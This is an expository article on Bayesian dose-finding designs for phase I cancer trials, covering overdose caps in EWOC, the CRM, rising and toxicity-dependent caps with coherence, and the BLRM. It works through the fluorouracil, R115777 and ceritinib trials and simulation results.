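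This result does not depend on a rising cap. In their 2010 simulations of the fluorouracil trial, Bartroff and Lai kept the cap at 25% and assumed ρ0 was at most 0.2. Over drugs drawn from the prior, 19.7% of doses were overdoses. The rule implies roughly 24% when the first patient receives a safe dose and each of the other 23 has a 25% risk. The gap is too large to be sampling error. When they fixed the true MTD at the 15th percentile of the prior, about 183 mg/m², and left the design unchanged, the share of overdoses rose to 46.0%, and 35.3% of patients had a DLT. The CRM did worse, with 65.1% overdoses and a DLT rate of 44.2%.

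The cap thus protects patients least when the drug is more toxic than the investigators expected, which is when patients need protection most. Its guarantee depends on the prior. If the investigators had good reason to spread their prior for the MTD evenly between 140 and 425 mg/m², the 25% limit already accounts for the chance of a drug this toxic. But if they chose the range for convenience, the 25% has no clear meaning for the patients in their trial.

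Bartroff and Lai tested one remedy for an optimistic prior, a cautious first stage for the first six of the 24 patients. In each group of three, two patients received a dose from a fixed ladder, as in the 3+3 rule, and the third received the EWOC dose. The other 18 patients received doses from one of two designs that also look ahead. With the more elaborate design, the first stage reduced overdoses of the drug with the low MTD from 39.4% to 33.4% and DLTs from 30.3% to 27.4%. With the simpler design, overdoses fell only from 42.3% to 41.1%. The cautious stage therefore helped somewhat, but most of the excess remained.

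### The cost of learning too little

Bartroff and Lai proposed these look-ahead designs because they thought myopic rules such as EWOC and the CRM yield too little information. They judged a whole trial by its global risk, defined as the sum of all the patients' losses plus the squared error of the final MTD estimate.

Investigators could in principle find the design with the smallest global risk by working backwards from the last patient, but they would have to find the best dose for every posterior distribution that could arise. Bartroff and Lai instead used an approximation called a rollout. For each dose the next patient might receive, the computer simulates the rest of the trial many times, giving every later patient the EWOC dose. The next patient then receives the dose with the smallest average total penalty. Bartroff and Lai cite a proof by Bayard that a rollout never has a higher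 risk than the rule it starts from, and that repeating the process once per patient would yield the optimal design.

One rollout of a 24-patient trial took 49 minutes on a desktop computer, while EWOC took 0.12 seconds. A hybrid design, built to cut this time, took 0.4 seconds. It gives a weighted average of the EWOC dose and a "learning" dose, which is chosen to reveal how steeply the DLT rate rises with dose. The learning dose has a weight of about a tenth, or slightly more while the MTD is still very uncertain.

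The rollout had a global risk of 0.81, the hybrid 0.92 and EWOC 1.13, so looking ahead reduced the risk by up to 28%. But the rollout overdosed 29.2% of patients, which is above the 25% cap, while EWOC overdosed 19.7%. The typical error of the final estimate fell only from about 39 mg to 36 mg, so much of the gain must have come from better doses during the trial. The hybrid is the more attractive compromise for investigators who want to stay near the cap. It overdosed 23.5% of patients, and its DLT rate of 24.7% was slightly below EWOC's.

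In the 2011 simulations, by contrast, looking ahead reduced overdoses. This is partly because the EWOC design used for comparison in 2011 had a cap that rose to 50%, a looser limit than the constant 25% cap used in 2010.

The results also depend on the loss function. Both studies penalized an overdose three times as heavily as an underdose. Bartroff and Lai report that when they scored patients by squared error, the CRM had a lower global risk than EWOC, and a rollout of the CRM had a lower risk than either. The simulations support looking ahead more firmly than they support EWOC over the CRM, because the ranking of EWOC and the CRM depends on how much worse an overdose is than an underdose.

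A low share of overdoses proves little by itself. With ten dose levels, the 3+3 rule overdosed fewer than 1% of patients without calculating any probabilities. But its global risk was 1.87, well above EWOC's, mostly because it gave so many patients doses far below the MTD.

### A penalty without an upper limit

The losses in these designs treat an extreme overdose as a larger version of a slight one. Mozgunov and Jaki (2019), in *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule*, proposed a penalty that grows without limit as the DLT rate approaches 0 or 1:

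penalty = (p − θ)² / (p^a × (1 − p)^(2 − a))

Here p is the probability of a DLT at the dose, and a is a number between 0 and 2 that sets the asymmetry. The numerator is the squared distance between p and the target. The denominator shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, which increases the penalty. A smaller a makes the penalty rise faster as p approaches 1 and more slowly as p approaches 0. The next patient receives the dose with the smallest expected penalty under the posterior.

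Mozgunov and Jaki illustrate the rule with two doses, each given to ten patients. Two patients had a DLT at the lower dose and four at the higher one, and the target is 30%. The estimates of 20% and 40% are equally far from the target, so the squared distance favors neither dose. When a is 1, the new penalty is smaller for the higher dose, because a rate near one half has a larger variance and the rule allows for that uncertainty. When a is 0.5, the penalty is smaller for the lower dose.

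The new penalty differs most from squared distance at extreme DLT rates. With a target of 30% and *a* = 0.5, the penalty for a dose with a 90% DLT rate is about 350 times that for a dose with a 40% rate, compared with 36 times under squared distance. The new penalty would therefore give heavy weight to the worst case in the six-MTD example (an MTD of 175 and a dose of 225) even when that case is improbable, whereas EWOC's cap does not.

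The parameter a is less intuitive to choose than a cap. Mozgunov and Jaki suggest asking investigators to compare two DLT rates equally far above and below the target, and to say up to what distance they would always prefer the lower one. If the answer is almost as far as the scale allows, a is about 0.3 for a target of 25%. Investigators can then say how cautious they are, but they can no longer tell a patient that the chance of an overdose is at most a stated number.

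The cleanest test compares the ordinary CRM with a version that differs only in this penalty. Mozgunov and Jaki simulated trials of 30 patients with six dose levels and a target of 25%, 40,000 times for each of six possible drugs. With a at 0.3, an average of 6.24 patients per trial had a DLT, compared with 7.03 under the ordinary CRM. The new penalty thus spared roughly one patient in 38 a severe side effect, a small gain, with almost no loss of accuracy. The preprint, Mozgunov and Jaki (2018), *Improving Safety of the Continual Reassessment Method via a Modified Allocation Rule*, gives the results for each drug. For the most toxic drug, the version with the new penalty found the right dose in 69% of trials and the ordinary CRM in 66%. For the least toxic, both did so in about 60%.

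Another simulation replayed a real trial of everolimus with two other drugs in breast cancer, taking the DLTs at each dose in a random order. Under the ordinary CRM, 21 patients were treated and ten had a DLT before the toxicity would have led clinicians to stop. With the new penalty, the trial would have stopped after nine patients and four DLTs. These results come from a single random ordering. In orderings where any of the first three patients had a DLT, the two versions gave identical doses.

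Mozgunov and Jaki report a larger advantage over EWOC with a fixed cap of 25%. In trials of 40 patients with a target of 33%, their most cautious version, with a = 0.1, caused about as many DLTs as EWOC on average across ten possible drugs. It found the right dose in 68% of trials, 16 percentage points more often than EWOC, which badly underestimated the MTD of several drugs. EWOC also caused nearly one more DLT per trial for the two most toxic drugs. But Mozgunov and Jaki used the new penalty with a CRM that had one unknown, while EWOC had its usual two, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the simpler model.

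## The R115777 trial: relaxing the cap as evidence grows

In many of the trials they designed, Tighiouart and Rogatko raised the cap on the probability of overdose as results came in. A low cap protected the first patients, and a higher one later brought doses closer to the best estimate of the MTD.

One of these trials began in 1999 at the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia. It tested R115777, a drug that blocks farnesyltransferase, an enzyme that modifies several proteins so that they can function. Patients with advanced, incurable cancer took the drug by mouth for 21 days and then took a seven-day break from it. The investigators defined a DLT as a side effect, at least possibly caused by R115777, that by the third week reached grade 4 in the blood or grade 3 elsewhere, apart from hair loss, nausea and vomiting.

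The target toxicity rate θ was one third. Doses could range from 60 to 600 mg/m², and the investigators assumed the MTD was equally likely to be anywhere in that range. They initially set α at 0.3 as a compromise between the drug's possible benefit and its side effects. The formula then gives a dose of 60 + 0.3 × 540, or 222 mg/m², for a second patient. The investigators later raised α in small steps to 0.5. At 0.5, the EWOC dose is the posterior median of the MTD, which was 328 mg/m² after 33 patients.

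A cap of α = 0.5 is compatible with a target DLT rate of θ = 1/3. Tighiouart and Rogatko stress that investigators choose α and θ separately, and that an α above θ does not necessarily lead to a DLT rate above θ.

### Why investigators raise the cap

At the start of a trial, the MTD could be almost anywhere in the dose range, so a low α guards against doses far above it. Tighiouart and Rogatko argue that patients become less likely to receive such doses as evidence accumulates. Investigators can then accept a higher chance of overdose, because any overdose will probably be slight.

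A cap that stays low keeps many patients below the dose they could tolerate. It can also leave a gap between the doses given during the trial and the dose recommended at the end. Wheeler and colleagues cite Berry and colleagues' concern that if the final estimate is the posterior mean or median, it may be much larger than any dose a patient received. Phase II patients would then get that untried dose. The gap closes as the posterior narrows, but a trial of 30 or 40 patients may end long before that.

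The R115777 trial ended with a wide posterior for the MTD. The 95% interval, 160.5 to 536.1 mg/m², still covered about 70% of the original dose range, and the median was 328, almost unchanged from 330 before the first patient. The table compares the expected excess over the MTD and the expected shortfall below it for a second patient and for the 34th. The figures for the 34th patient are based on a bell-curve approximation to the posterior with a standard deviation of 96 mg/m², which roughly matches the width of the interval.

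| Patient and cap | Dose (mg/m²) | Expected excess (mg/m²) | Expected shortfall (mg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second patient, α = 0.3 | 222 | 24 | 132 |
| 34th patient, if α had stayed at 0.3 | about 278 | 18 | 68 |
| 34th patient, α = 0.5 | 328 | 38 | 38 |

By the 34th patient, the higher cap added about 50 mg/m² to the dose. It reduced the expected shortfall by 30 mg/m² and increased the expected excess by 20 mg/m². The expected excess was larger than for the second patient, so the argument that late overdoses are smaller did not hold in this trial. The posterior had narrowed, but not enough to offset the higher cap.

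When α is 0.3, the implied penalty for a milligram of overdose is 2.3 times the penalty for a milligram of underdose. Raising α to 0.5 also makes the two penalties equal. There is no obvious reason for their ratio to depend on when a patient enrols. The change makes sense for investigators who mainly fear large overdoses and consider small misses in either direction about equally bad. But their cap should depend on how narrow the posterior is, which the number of patients treated indicates only roughly.

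### Why a fixed cap never raises the dose after a DLT

If a patient has just reacted badly to a drug, doctors would be reluctant to give the next patient a higher dose. *Coherence principles in dose-finding studies* (Cheung, 2005) formalizes this reluctance by defining a design as coherent if it never raises the dose right after a patient has a DLT and never lowers it right after a patient has none.

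EWOC with a fixed α is coherent from the second patient onwards. To see why, take any dose t and compare one possible MTD below t with another above it. A DLT is more probable if the true MTD is the lower of the two, so when one occurs, the lower value gains weight relative to the higher. This is true of every such pair, so the total probability below t cannot fall. Since that holds for every t, no posterior quantile can rise. The next dose is the α-quantile, so it cannot rise either. The same argument in reverse shows that the dose cannot fall after a patient without a DLT.

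Tighiouart and Rogatko give this proof for a model in which the MTD is the only unknown. The proof's only assumption about the curve is that a higher MTD never makes a DLT at a given dose more probable. They also note Cheung's finding that the CRM is coherent in its original form but can lose coherence when investigators add ad hoc modifications.

Raising α is a modification of this kind. Suppose a patient has a DLT at a dose with a 25% probability of being an overdose, and the DLT raises that probability to 29%. If the cap stays at 25%, the next dose must be lower. But if the investigators have raised the cap to 30%, the next patient receives a higher dose than the one that just caused a DLT. In general, the dose rises after a DLT whenever the cap increases by more than the DLT increased the probability of overdose.

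Wheeler (2016) proved in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control* that some such increase always exists, as long as the posterior leaves some probability above the current dose. He then simulated the fluorouracil trial with a fixed cap of 25%, a true MTD of 300 mg/m² and a DLT rate of 8% at the lowest dose. After each patient, he calculated how high the next cap would have to be to raise the dose if that patient had a DLT.

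In one simulated trial, patient 24 had a DLT at 260 mg/m². With the cap, α, unchanged at 0.25, patient 25 received 252 mg/m². Raising α to 0.30 would have been enough to give patient 25 more than 260 mg/m², and Tighiouart and Rogatko used this same increase of 0.05 per patient in a later trial. Earlier in the simulated trial, α would have had to rise further, to 0.50 after a DLT in the second patient and to 0.35 after one in the tenth. Each result shifts the posterior less as data accumulate, so a smaller increase in α is enough to raise the dose after a DLT.

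Wheeler repeated the exercise in 100 simulated trials for each of six set-ups. On the continuous dose range, the cap needed to raise the dose after a DLT fell to an average of 0.32 by patient 40. With fixed dose levels it stayed around 0.40 for most of the trial, because the exact dose has to move further before it rounds to the next level. With six evenly spaced levels, however, any such increase was at least 57 mg/m². Strong priors allowed incoherence at lower caps. With priors that carried as much weight as ten patients' results, a cap of 0.30 was enough on average by patient 10. Investigators who are confident about the MTD beforehand therefore have to be more careful about raising the cap.

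Coherence has limits as a standard. It compares each dose with the previous patient's result, which may not be known in time. *Escalation with Overdose Control Using Time to Toxicity* describes a version of EWOC for toxicities that can appear late, in which the next dose is higher the longer the latest patient has gone without a DLT. The paper states that coherence in escalation has no practical interpretation in that setting. Wages, Iasonos and colleagues, in *Coherence principles in interval-based dose finding*, use a simulated example to show that two newer designs, the Bayesian optimal interval method and the Keyboard method, are not coherent.

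### The hybrid design

Chu, Lin and Shih proposed a fixed schedule for raising the cap in *Unifying CRM and EWOC designs for phase I cancer clinical trials* (2009). Their hybrid design starts at a low α and raises it in equal steps, reaching 0.5 once half the patients have been treated. Later patients receive the posterior median. In a trial of 40 patients with a starting α of 0.25, each step is 0.25/19, or about 0.013.

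In their simulations, the hybrid generally converged on the MTD faster than EWOC with a fixed cap and overdosed a smaller share of patients than the CRM. Both advantages were clearest when the true MTD was above the middle of the dose range. Tighiouart and Rogatko point out that with a flat prior and an MTD close to the starting dose, the median settles near the true value only after many patients' results. A timetable that switches to the median halfway through can then overdose most of the remaining patients.

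If the prior is right and each patient receives exactly the capped dose, the expected number of overdoses is the sum of the caps. For the 39 patients after the first, that sum is 9.75 with a fixed cap of 0.25 and 17 with the hybrid. Starting the hybrid at 0.10 instead of 0.25 lowers its total only to 15.5, because the cap is still 0.5 for half the trial. The starting value therefore matters much less than when the cap reaches 0.5.

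The hybrid's cap rises on schedule whether or not the latest patient had a DLT, so the design can be incoherent. Bartroff and Lai's rising cap had the same problem. They prevented it by allowing only doses below the last one after a DLT, and only doses above it after a patient without a DLT.

### A cap that rises only when patients have no DLT

Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander tied the cap to the patients' results instead. Their toxicity-dependent bound for patient n + 1, as Wheeler and colleagues define it, is

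α_(n+1) = min{0.5, α_min + (0.5 − α_min) × k/S}

Here α_min is the starting cap, k is the number of patients without a DLT so far, and S is the number needed for the cap to reach 0.5. Both counts exclude the first patient because a DLT in that patient would end the trial.

Investigators choose S before the trial. Suppose they want the cap to reach 0.5 about halfway through a trial of N patients. Near the MTD, a share 1 − θ of patients should have no DLT, so they set

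S = (N/2 − 1) × (1 − θ)

With 40 patients and θ at one third, S is 19 × 2/3, or 12⅔. If the starting cap is 0.25, each patient without a DLT adds 0.25 divided by 12⅔, which is about 0.02.

If patients 2 to 10 have no DLT, the cap for patient 11 is 0.25 + 9 × 0.0197, or 0.43. If patient 11 then has a DLT, the cap stays at 0.43 for patient 12. Under the hybrid, the cap would be only 0.37 for patient 11, but it would rise to 0.38 for patient 12 despite the DLT.

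The pace therefore depends on how toxic the drug turns out to be. If nobody has a DLT, patient 15 is the first to receive the median. If one patient in three has a DLT, the cap reaches 0.5 at around patient 21, as in the hybrid. If half the patients do, it reaches 0.5 at about patient 28.

This bound guarantees coherence. After a DLT the cap does not change, so the proof for a fixed cap applies and the dose cannot rise. After a patient without a DLT, the posterior shifts towards higher doses and the cap rises, so the dose cannot fall. Any other schedule that raises the cap only after a patient without a DLT is coherent for the same reasons.

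However, the formula depends only on the number of patients, not on how much their results reveal about the MTD. Ten patients without a DLT at 150 mg/m² relax the cap as much as ten without one at 300 mg/m², although the second group is much better evidence that the MTD is high. The cap also never tightens again, so if the early patients have no DLTs and several later ones do, the posterior for the MTD shifts toward lower doses but the cap stays where it was.

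### What the relaxed caps achieved in simulation

Wheeler and colleagues compared seven versions of EWOC in the setting of the fluorouracil trial:

- a fixed cap of 0.25
- Tighiouart and Rogatko's schedule, with a cap of 0.25 up to patient 9, then 0.05 more for each patient until it reaches 0.5
- the hybrid, starting at 0.10 or at 0.25
- the toxicity-dependent bound, starting at 0.10 or at 0.25
- a simpler rule that starts at 0.10 and adds 0.05 after each patient without a DLT

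The simulations covered ten scenarios, with true MTDs from 165 to 400 mg/m² and both steep and shallow curves. Each combination of scenario and version had 1,000 trials of 40 patients on a continuous dose range and another 1,000 with six dose levels. The prior, which replaced the original design's uniform one, put the average MTD at 254 mg/m² but allowed values far above the dose range.

Incoherent steps were rare. On the continuous range, Tighiouart and Rogatko's schedule had the most. In its worst scenario, they occurred at 21 of the 5,000 cap increases (0.42%), and so in at most about one trial in 50. The hybrid never exceeded 0.08%. The incoherent increases averaged 3.5 mg/m², and the largest was 11 mg/m². With six dose levels, the three versions that permit incoherent steps produced only five in 30,000 simulated trials, but each raised the dose by 50 mg/m².

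These low rates are compatible with Wheeler's earlier finding that small increases in α can be enough to cause an incoherent step. Tighiouart and Rogatko's schedule raises α between patients 10 and 14, when a DLT still shifts the posterior enough that an extra 0.05 seldom outweighs it. The hybrid raises α by smaller amounts and stops by patient 21. A schedule that waited until patient 30 to raise α would probably produce more incoherent steps.

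Wheeler and colleagues nevertheless consider coherence a serious ethical matter, and they worry that even rare violations could discourage clinicians from using these designs. They cite a review showing that EWOC was already rarely used, in three of 1,235 phase I cancer trials published between 1991 and 2006.

Requiring coherence barely reduced performance in their simulations. With six dose levels and an MTD above the lowest, the share of patients treated at the MTD was 0.2 to 1 percentage point higher under the hybrid starting at 0.25 than under the toxicity-dependent bound with the same start. The coherent and incoherent versions with rising caps gave final estimates of about equal accuracy. With so small a difference, there is little reason to accept a schedule that can raise the dose after a DLT.

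Choosing between a fixed cap and a rising one is harder. The fixed cap of 0.25 led to the fewest DLTs on average, although the advantage was slight with six dose levels. But its final estimates were mostly worse. On the continuous range, every version with a rising cap had a smaller typical error than the fixed cap in nine of the ten scenarios. With six levels, the versions with rising caps scored at least 0.90 on an accuracy index in five scenarios, compared with three for the fixed cap. The index is 1 if a design always selects the right level and 0 if it selects levels at random.

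With the fixed cap, the posterior median tended to overestimate the MTD, and the dose that the next patient would have received tended to underestimate it. Berry and colleagues were worried about this gap between the two estimates. The median probably drifted upwards because the prior allowed very high values and patients treated below the MTD provide little evidence about how far above their doses it lies. Wheeler and colleagues advise against using the median with a fixed cap. The next dose was the better estimate, and on the continuous range its accuracy index was similar to those of the versions with rising caps.

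The exceptions were drugs with a low MTD. The fixed cap had the smaller typical error in the scenario where the MTD was 175 mg/m² and the curve was shallow, with a DLT rate of 30% at the lowest dose. When the MTD was the lowest of the six levels, the fixed cap also treated the most patients at the right dose, 66.1% in one scenario and 40.2% in the other. In the other eight scenarios, it treated the fewest at that dose. A rising cap therefore helps if the drug is milder than a cautious start assumes and does harm if it is more toxic, and investigators don't know which is true when they write the schedule.

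A bound that responds to DLTs only partly solves this problem. In the shallow scenario, even the highest dose caused a DLT in only 60% of patients, and doses slightly above the MTD caused DLTs at barely more than the target rate. Most patients at those doses have no DLT, and each patient without one loosens the cap a little further.

Wheeler and colleagues also simulated two drugs whose curves lacked the logistic shape that the model assumes, both with an MTD of 250 mg/m². On the continuous range, the fixed cap gave the smallest share of overdoses and treated the second-largest share of patients close to the MTD. With six levels, it again gave the fewest overdoses, and about as many patients received the MTD as under the other versions, but it recommended the correct level least often. For these two drugs, a rising cap gave patients in the trial little benefit and overdosed them more often,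 while the better recommendation would have benefited patients in later trials. With the logistic curves and a higher MTD, a rising cap also gave more of the trial's own patients the right dose.

The choice of starting cap had a smaller effect, as expected from the sums of the caps. Versions starting at 0.10 assigned more patients to the lowest doses than those starting at 0.25. The hybrid and the toxicity-dependent bound also led to slightly fewer DLTs with the lower start. The share of patients at doses with a DLT rate near the target barely changed.

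Wheeler recommends that investigators fix the schedule for α before the trial and simulate it for their own dose levels and priors. If they adjust α during the trial, they may choose the dose they want and then set the cap to permit it. The cap would no longer limit their decisions, even though every dose would still comply with it.

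## The ceritinib trial: capping the probability of an excessive toxicity rate

The designs described so far cap the probability that a dose lies above the MTD. A popular variant instead caps the probability that a dose's DLT rate is too high. Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer (2008), statisticians at Novartis, proposed it in *Critical aspects of the Bayesian approach to phase I cancer trials*. Novartis later used it in a Japanese trial of ceritinib, a drug that blocks ALK, an enzyme that drives some lung cancers. Investigators could choose a dose only if the probability that it caused DLTs in 33% or more of patients was below 25%.

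### The Bayesian logistic regression model

The variant takes its name, the Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM), from its dose-toxicity curve:

logit P(DLT | dose = x) = a + b × log(x / x_ref), with b > 0

Here x_ref is a reference dose the investigators pick. At that dose the logarithm is zero, so a alone sets the DLT rate there, while b sets how steeply the rate climbs. The fluorouracil model used the dose itself, but this one uses its logarithm, so going from 10 to 20 mg shifts the logit as much as going from 100 to 200 mg.

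The investigators give a and log b normal priors. *Improving the Performance of Bayesian Logistic Regression Model with Overdose Control* (Zhang, Chiang and Wang, 2021) uses a typical prior, which assumes very little about the DLT rate at the reference dose. The rate's prior median is one third, and its 95% range is from about 1% to 96%.

After each group of patients, a computer updates the curve and works out, for every dose, the probability that its DLT rate falls in each of three ranges. In the ceritinib trial, these were under-dosing (below 16%), target (16% to 33%) and excessive (33% or more). The original proposal split the top range into excessive and unacceptable rates, but designers often merge the two. The rule then has two steps:

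1. Bar every dose whose probability of an excessive rate is 25% or more.
2. Among the doses that remain, choose the one most likely to have a rate in the target range.

### Two names for the same event

If the DLT rate rises with the dose, a dose is above the MTD exactly when its DLT rate is above θ:

x > γ if and only if P(DLT | dose = x) > θ

The two statements therefore have the same posterior probability, so when θ is 33%, a 25% cap on the probability that the toxicity rate exceeds 33% is the same as a 25% cap on the probability that the dose exceeds the MTD. Designers differ in where they set the limit and how they choose among the doses it allows.

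The limit in EWOC is the target itself, whereas in the BLRM it is the top of the target range. Zhang and colleagues warn that users often confuse the two. A BLRM design with a target range of 16% to 33% aims for a rate of roughly 25%, but a dose with a 30% rate is still on target. The same dose would be an overdose under EWOC with θ at 25%. The BLRM's cap is therefore looser for investigators who want a rate of 25%.

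The second difference has the opposite effect. EWOC gives the highest allowed dose, whereas the BLRM may choose a lower one. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical trial that has three patients at each of 10, 25, 50 and 100 mg and no DLTs. The table gives the probabilities for 100 mg and the three untested doses above it.

| Dose (mg) | Rate below 16% | Rate from 16% to 33% | Rate of 33% or more |
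|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77.7% | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| 200 | 51.0% | 20.0% | 29.0% |
| 400 | 34.4% | 19.0% | 46.7% |
| 800 | 23.9% | 16.7% | 59.5% |

If the cap were 50% and the investigators could skip levels, EWOC would give the next patient 400 mg, the highest dose under the cap. The BLRM would select 200 mg, because that dose has a 20% chance of being in the target range, compared with 19% for 400 mg. With the same posterior, limit and cap, the BLRM never selects a higher dose than EWOC.

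### Four doses of ceritinib

*Phase I Study of Ceritinib (LDK378) in Japanese Patients* (Nishio, Murakami and colleagues, 2015) reports on 20 patients, 19 of whom had lung cancer. Standard treatment had failed or did not exist for them, and 16 had already taken another ALK inhibitor.

The investigators started at 300 mg a day because no DLTs had occurred at that dose in an earlier global trial, and the BLRM predicted an MTD above 700 mg, with a low probability of overdose at 600 mg. They planned to treat three to six patients at each dose and at least six at the recommended dose. They counted DLTs over a three-day run-in and the first 21-day cycle.

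| Daily dose (mg) | Patients in the escalation | Patients with a DLT |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 0 |
| 450 | 6 | 0 |
| 600 | 4 | 1 |
| 750 | 6 | 1 |

The DLT at 600 mg was a rise in lipase, a pancreatic enzyme, which resolved when the patient paused the drug. The DLT at 750 mg was a liver injury, and that patient left the trial. The twentieth patient received 750 mg in a second part of the trial meant for people whose cancer had progressed on alectinib, another ALK inhibitor.

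Nishio and colleagues set the MTD at 750 mg, the highest dose tested. The probability that this dose had an excessive DLT rate was 7.3%, far below the 25% cap. Unlike the cap in the original EWOC design, this one applied to the final choice of MTD as well as to the doses given during the trial.

One DLT in six patients is weak evidence that a dose is safe. With a flat prior on the DLT rate at 750 mg and no information from other doses, the probability of a rate of 33% or more would be about 27%, enough to bar the dose. The reported probability was only 7.3% because the model also used its own prior and data from the 13 patients at lower doses, only one of whom had a DLT. Whether 750 mg satisfied the cap therefore depended heavily on the assumed dose-toxicity curve.

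The cap did rule out a dose in a trial of an intravenous drug that *Pharmacokinetic Measurements in Dose Finding Model Guided by Escalation with Overdose Control* reanalyses. The paper lists 20 participants at doses from 0.1 to 50 units. Nobody had a DLT at 10 units or below, but one of five did at 30 units and one of three at 50. The BLRM then gave a probability above 25% that the DLT rate at 50 units was excessive, so the rule no longer allowed that dose. A version of the model that also used the drug's concentration in the blood ruled out 50 units too.

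Burnett and colleagues describe the ceritinib trial as giving each patient the largest dose allowed by the cap, but according to Nishio and colleagues, the model-based recommendation was generally the allowed dose most likely to be in the target range. The investigators and Novartis staff treated this recommendation as advice and made the decisions themselves, also considering blood concentrations and side effects from later cycles.

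The DLT rate covered only the first weeks, so later side effects mattered too. Nine of the 20 patients eventually had their dose reduced because of side effects, including five of the seven on 750 mg. Higher doses did not bring more responses. Tumours shrank enough to count as a partial response in all three lung-cancer patients on 300 mg, but in only two of six on 750 mg. These numbers are too small to rank the doses, and the patients differed in their earlier treatment.

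A later trial of three regimens gave firmer evidence. According to *Targeted Therapy in Advanced and Metastatic Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, 450 mg with a low-fat meal produced about the same response rate as 750 mg on an empty stomach, and the least stomach and bowel toxicity of the three. *The Emerging Therapeutic Landscape of ALK Inhibitors in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* gives 450 mg as the recommended dose. Food increases the absorption of ceritinib, as *Ceritinib for ALK-Rearrangement–Positive Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer* points out, so this result doesn't show that the phase I trial got the MTD wrong. But investigators could use the cap only to judge whether patients could tolerate 750 mg, not whether they needed that much.

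### Two DLTs at 25 mg, and a recommendation of 40 mg

Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer replaced the CRM because it had performed badly in a real trial. The trial had 15 possible doses, and *A207 NBG*, a guide to the statistical software package escalation, lists the first six as 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 15 and 20 mg. According to trialr, a related package, 15 patients received the four lowest doses without a DLT. The investigators then skipped two levels and gave 25 mg, the seventh dose, to two patients. Both had DLTs, but the CRM still recommended 40 mg for the next patients.

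A model with a single unknown can produce this seemingly absurd recommendation. One common version of the CRM updates its starting guesses by raising them all to the same power, which the statistician estimates from the data. As an invented example, suppose the guesses had been 1%, 1.5%, 2% and 2.5% at the four lowest doses, 5% at 25 mg and 17% at 40 mg. The power that best fits the data from the 17 patients is about 0.6, which gives DLT rates of 17% at 25 mg and 35% at 40 mg. If the target is 30%, the rate at 40 mg is closer to it than the rate at 25 mg.

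The two DLTs raised the whole curve. But a single power cannot raise the rate at 25 mg sharply while leaving the rates at the lowest doses near zero. The 15 patients without a DLT therefore held down the estimate at 25 mg. trialr's *A300 NeuenschwanderBransonGsponer* explains that Neuenschwander and his colleagues wanted more parameters so that they could estimate the entire curve more accurately. With a second parameter, the curve can stay low up to 10 mg and then climb steeply.

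A rough calculation, using trialr's prior for this trial and a reference dose of 250 mg, gives a probability of about 50% that the DLT rate exceeds 33% at 25 mg, and about 80% at 40 mg. A 25% cap on that probability would bar both doses, even if the best estimate of the rate at 25 mg were close to the target, because two patients leave so much uncertainty about it.

Neuenschwander and colleagues found that the new design and the CRM performed similarly in simulations. The case for the BLRM therefore depends less on average accuracy than on avoiding recommendations that no clinician would follow. A simpler precaution, limiting each dose increase, would also have helped. The example in Roche's *trial analysis*, a guide to software for such trials, combines the rule with such a limit. Below 20 mg, the next dose could be at most double the highest dose so far, which would have ruled out the step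 from 10 to 25 mg.

### Why escalation can stall

A cap that guards against recommendations like this one can also block steps that look reasonable. In the hypothetical trial in the table, 12 patients had no DLTs, and the probability that 100 mg was an underdose had reached 78%. Even 200 mg was more likely than not to be an underdose. But 200 mg also had a 29% probability of an excessive toxicity rate, so a 25% cap would rule it out and the next patients would have to receive 100 mg again.

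Nobody has taken 200 mg at this point, so the posterior for its DLT rate is wide, and the excessive range covers rates from 33% to 100%. The large gap between doses also makes it harder to escalate. The probability of an excessive rate is only 3.7% at 100 mg, so 150 mg would probably have stayed under the cap, but the trial's next level is 200 mg.

Zhang and colleagues, who work at Bristol Myers Squibb, cite simulations in which the BLRM was "excessively conservative", and they report seeing the same in real trials. They attribute this to the BLRM limiting overdosing without penalizing underdosing. They argue that EWOC, by contrast, penalizes doses both above and below the MTD.

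That diagnosis does not fit their own example. Given the same posterior, limit and cap, EWOC would also bar 200 mg unless it rounded up to the nearest level or used a tolerance like the ones Tighiouart and Rogatko allow. The obstacle here is the cap combined with widely spaced doses. A cap of 30%, which many BLRM trials use, would have let the trial continue.

### Rules that override the cap

Zhang and colleagues propose four rules, each of which the investigators would check before applying the cap. If the condition in the chosen rule holds, the dose goes up one level even if the cap would forbid it. If not, the usual BLRM procedure decides. The first rule raises the dose when

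α × P(under) > (1 − α) × P(over)

where both probabilities refer to the current dose. P(under) is the probability that its DLT rate is below the target range, and P(over) the probability that it is above. With α at 0.25, underdosing must be more than three times as probable as overdosing. At 100 mg, the left side is 0.25 × 0.777, or 0.194, and the right side is 0.75 × 0.037, or 0.028, so the next patients receive 200 mg.

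The second rule compares the current dose with the next one:

P(under at the current dose) > r × P(over at the next dose)

Here r is the next dose divided by the current one, so a bigger step needs stronger evidence. For the step to 200 mg, r is 2, and 0.777 exceeds 2 × 0.290 = 0.580. The third and fourth rules repeat the first and second, but divide each probability by the width of its range. This favours escalation because the under-dosing range is 16 percentage points wide and the excessive range is 67.

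The first rule's obvious weakness is that it doesn't account for the dose the next patients will receive. If the level after 100 mg were 400 mg, the rule would still allow the step, although the probability of an excessive rate at 400 mg is 47%. The second rule would forbid it, because 4 × 0.467 is far more than 0.777. The fourth rule accounts for the size of the step but would still allow it, because dividing by the widths raises the left side so much.

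To test the rules, Zhang and colleagues simulated trials of up to 45 patients in groups of three, with seven doses from 10 to 800 mg and a cap of 30%. They ran each design 1,000 times on each of three drugs. The table gives the results for a drug with an S-shaped curve. Its DLT rate was 5% at 100 mg, 23% at 200 mg and 58% at 400 mg, so the right choice was 200 mg.

| Design | Trials that chose 200 mg | Trials that ended without an MTD | Average patients at 100 mg | Average patients above 200 mg |
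|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLRM with the cap alone | 56.1% | 34.5% | 14.3 | 2.6 |
| First rule | 74.9% | 13.7% | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Second rule | 62.1% | 29.0% | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| Third rule | 73.7% | 12.9% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Fourth rule | 74.2% | 12.7% | 6.7 | 4.6 |

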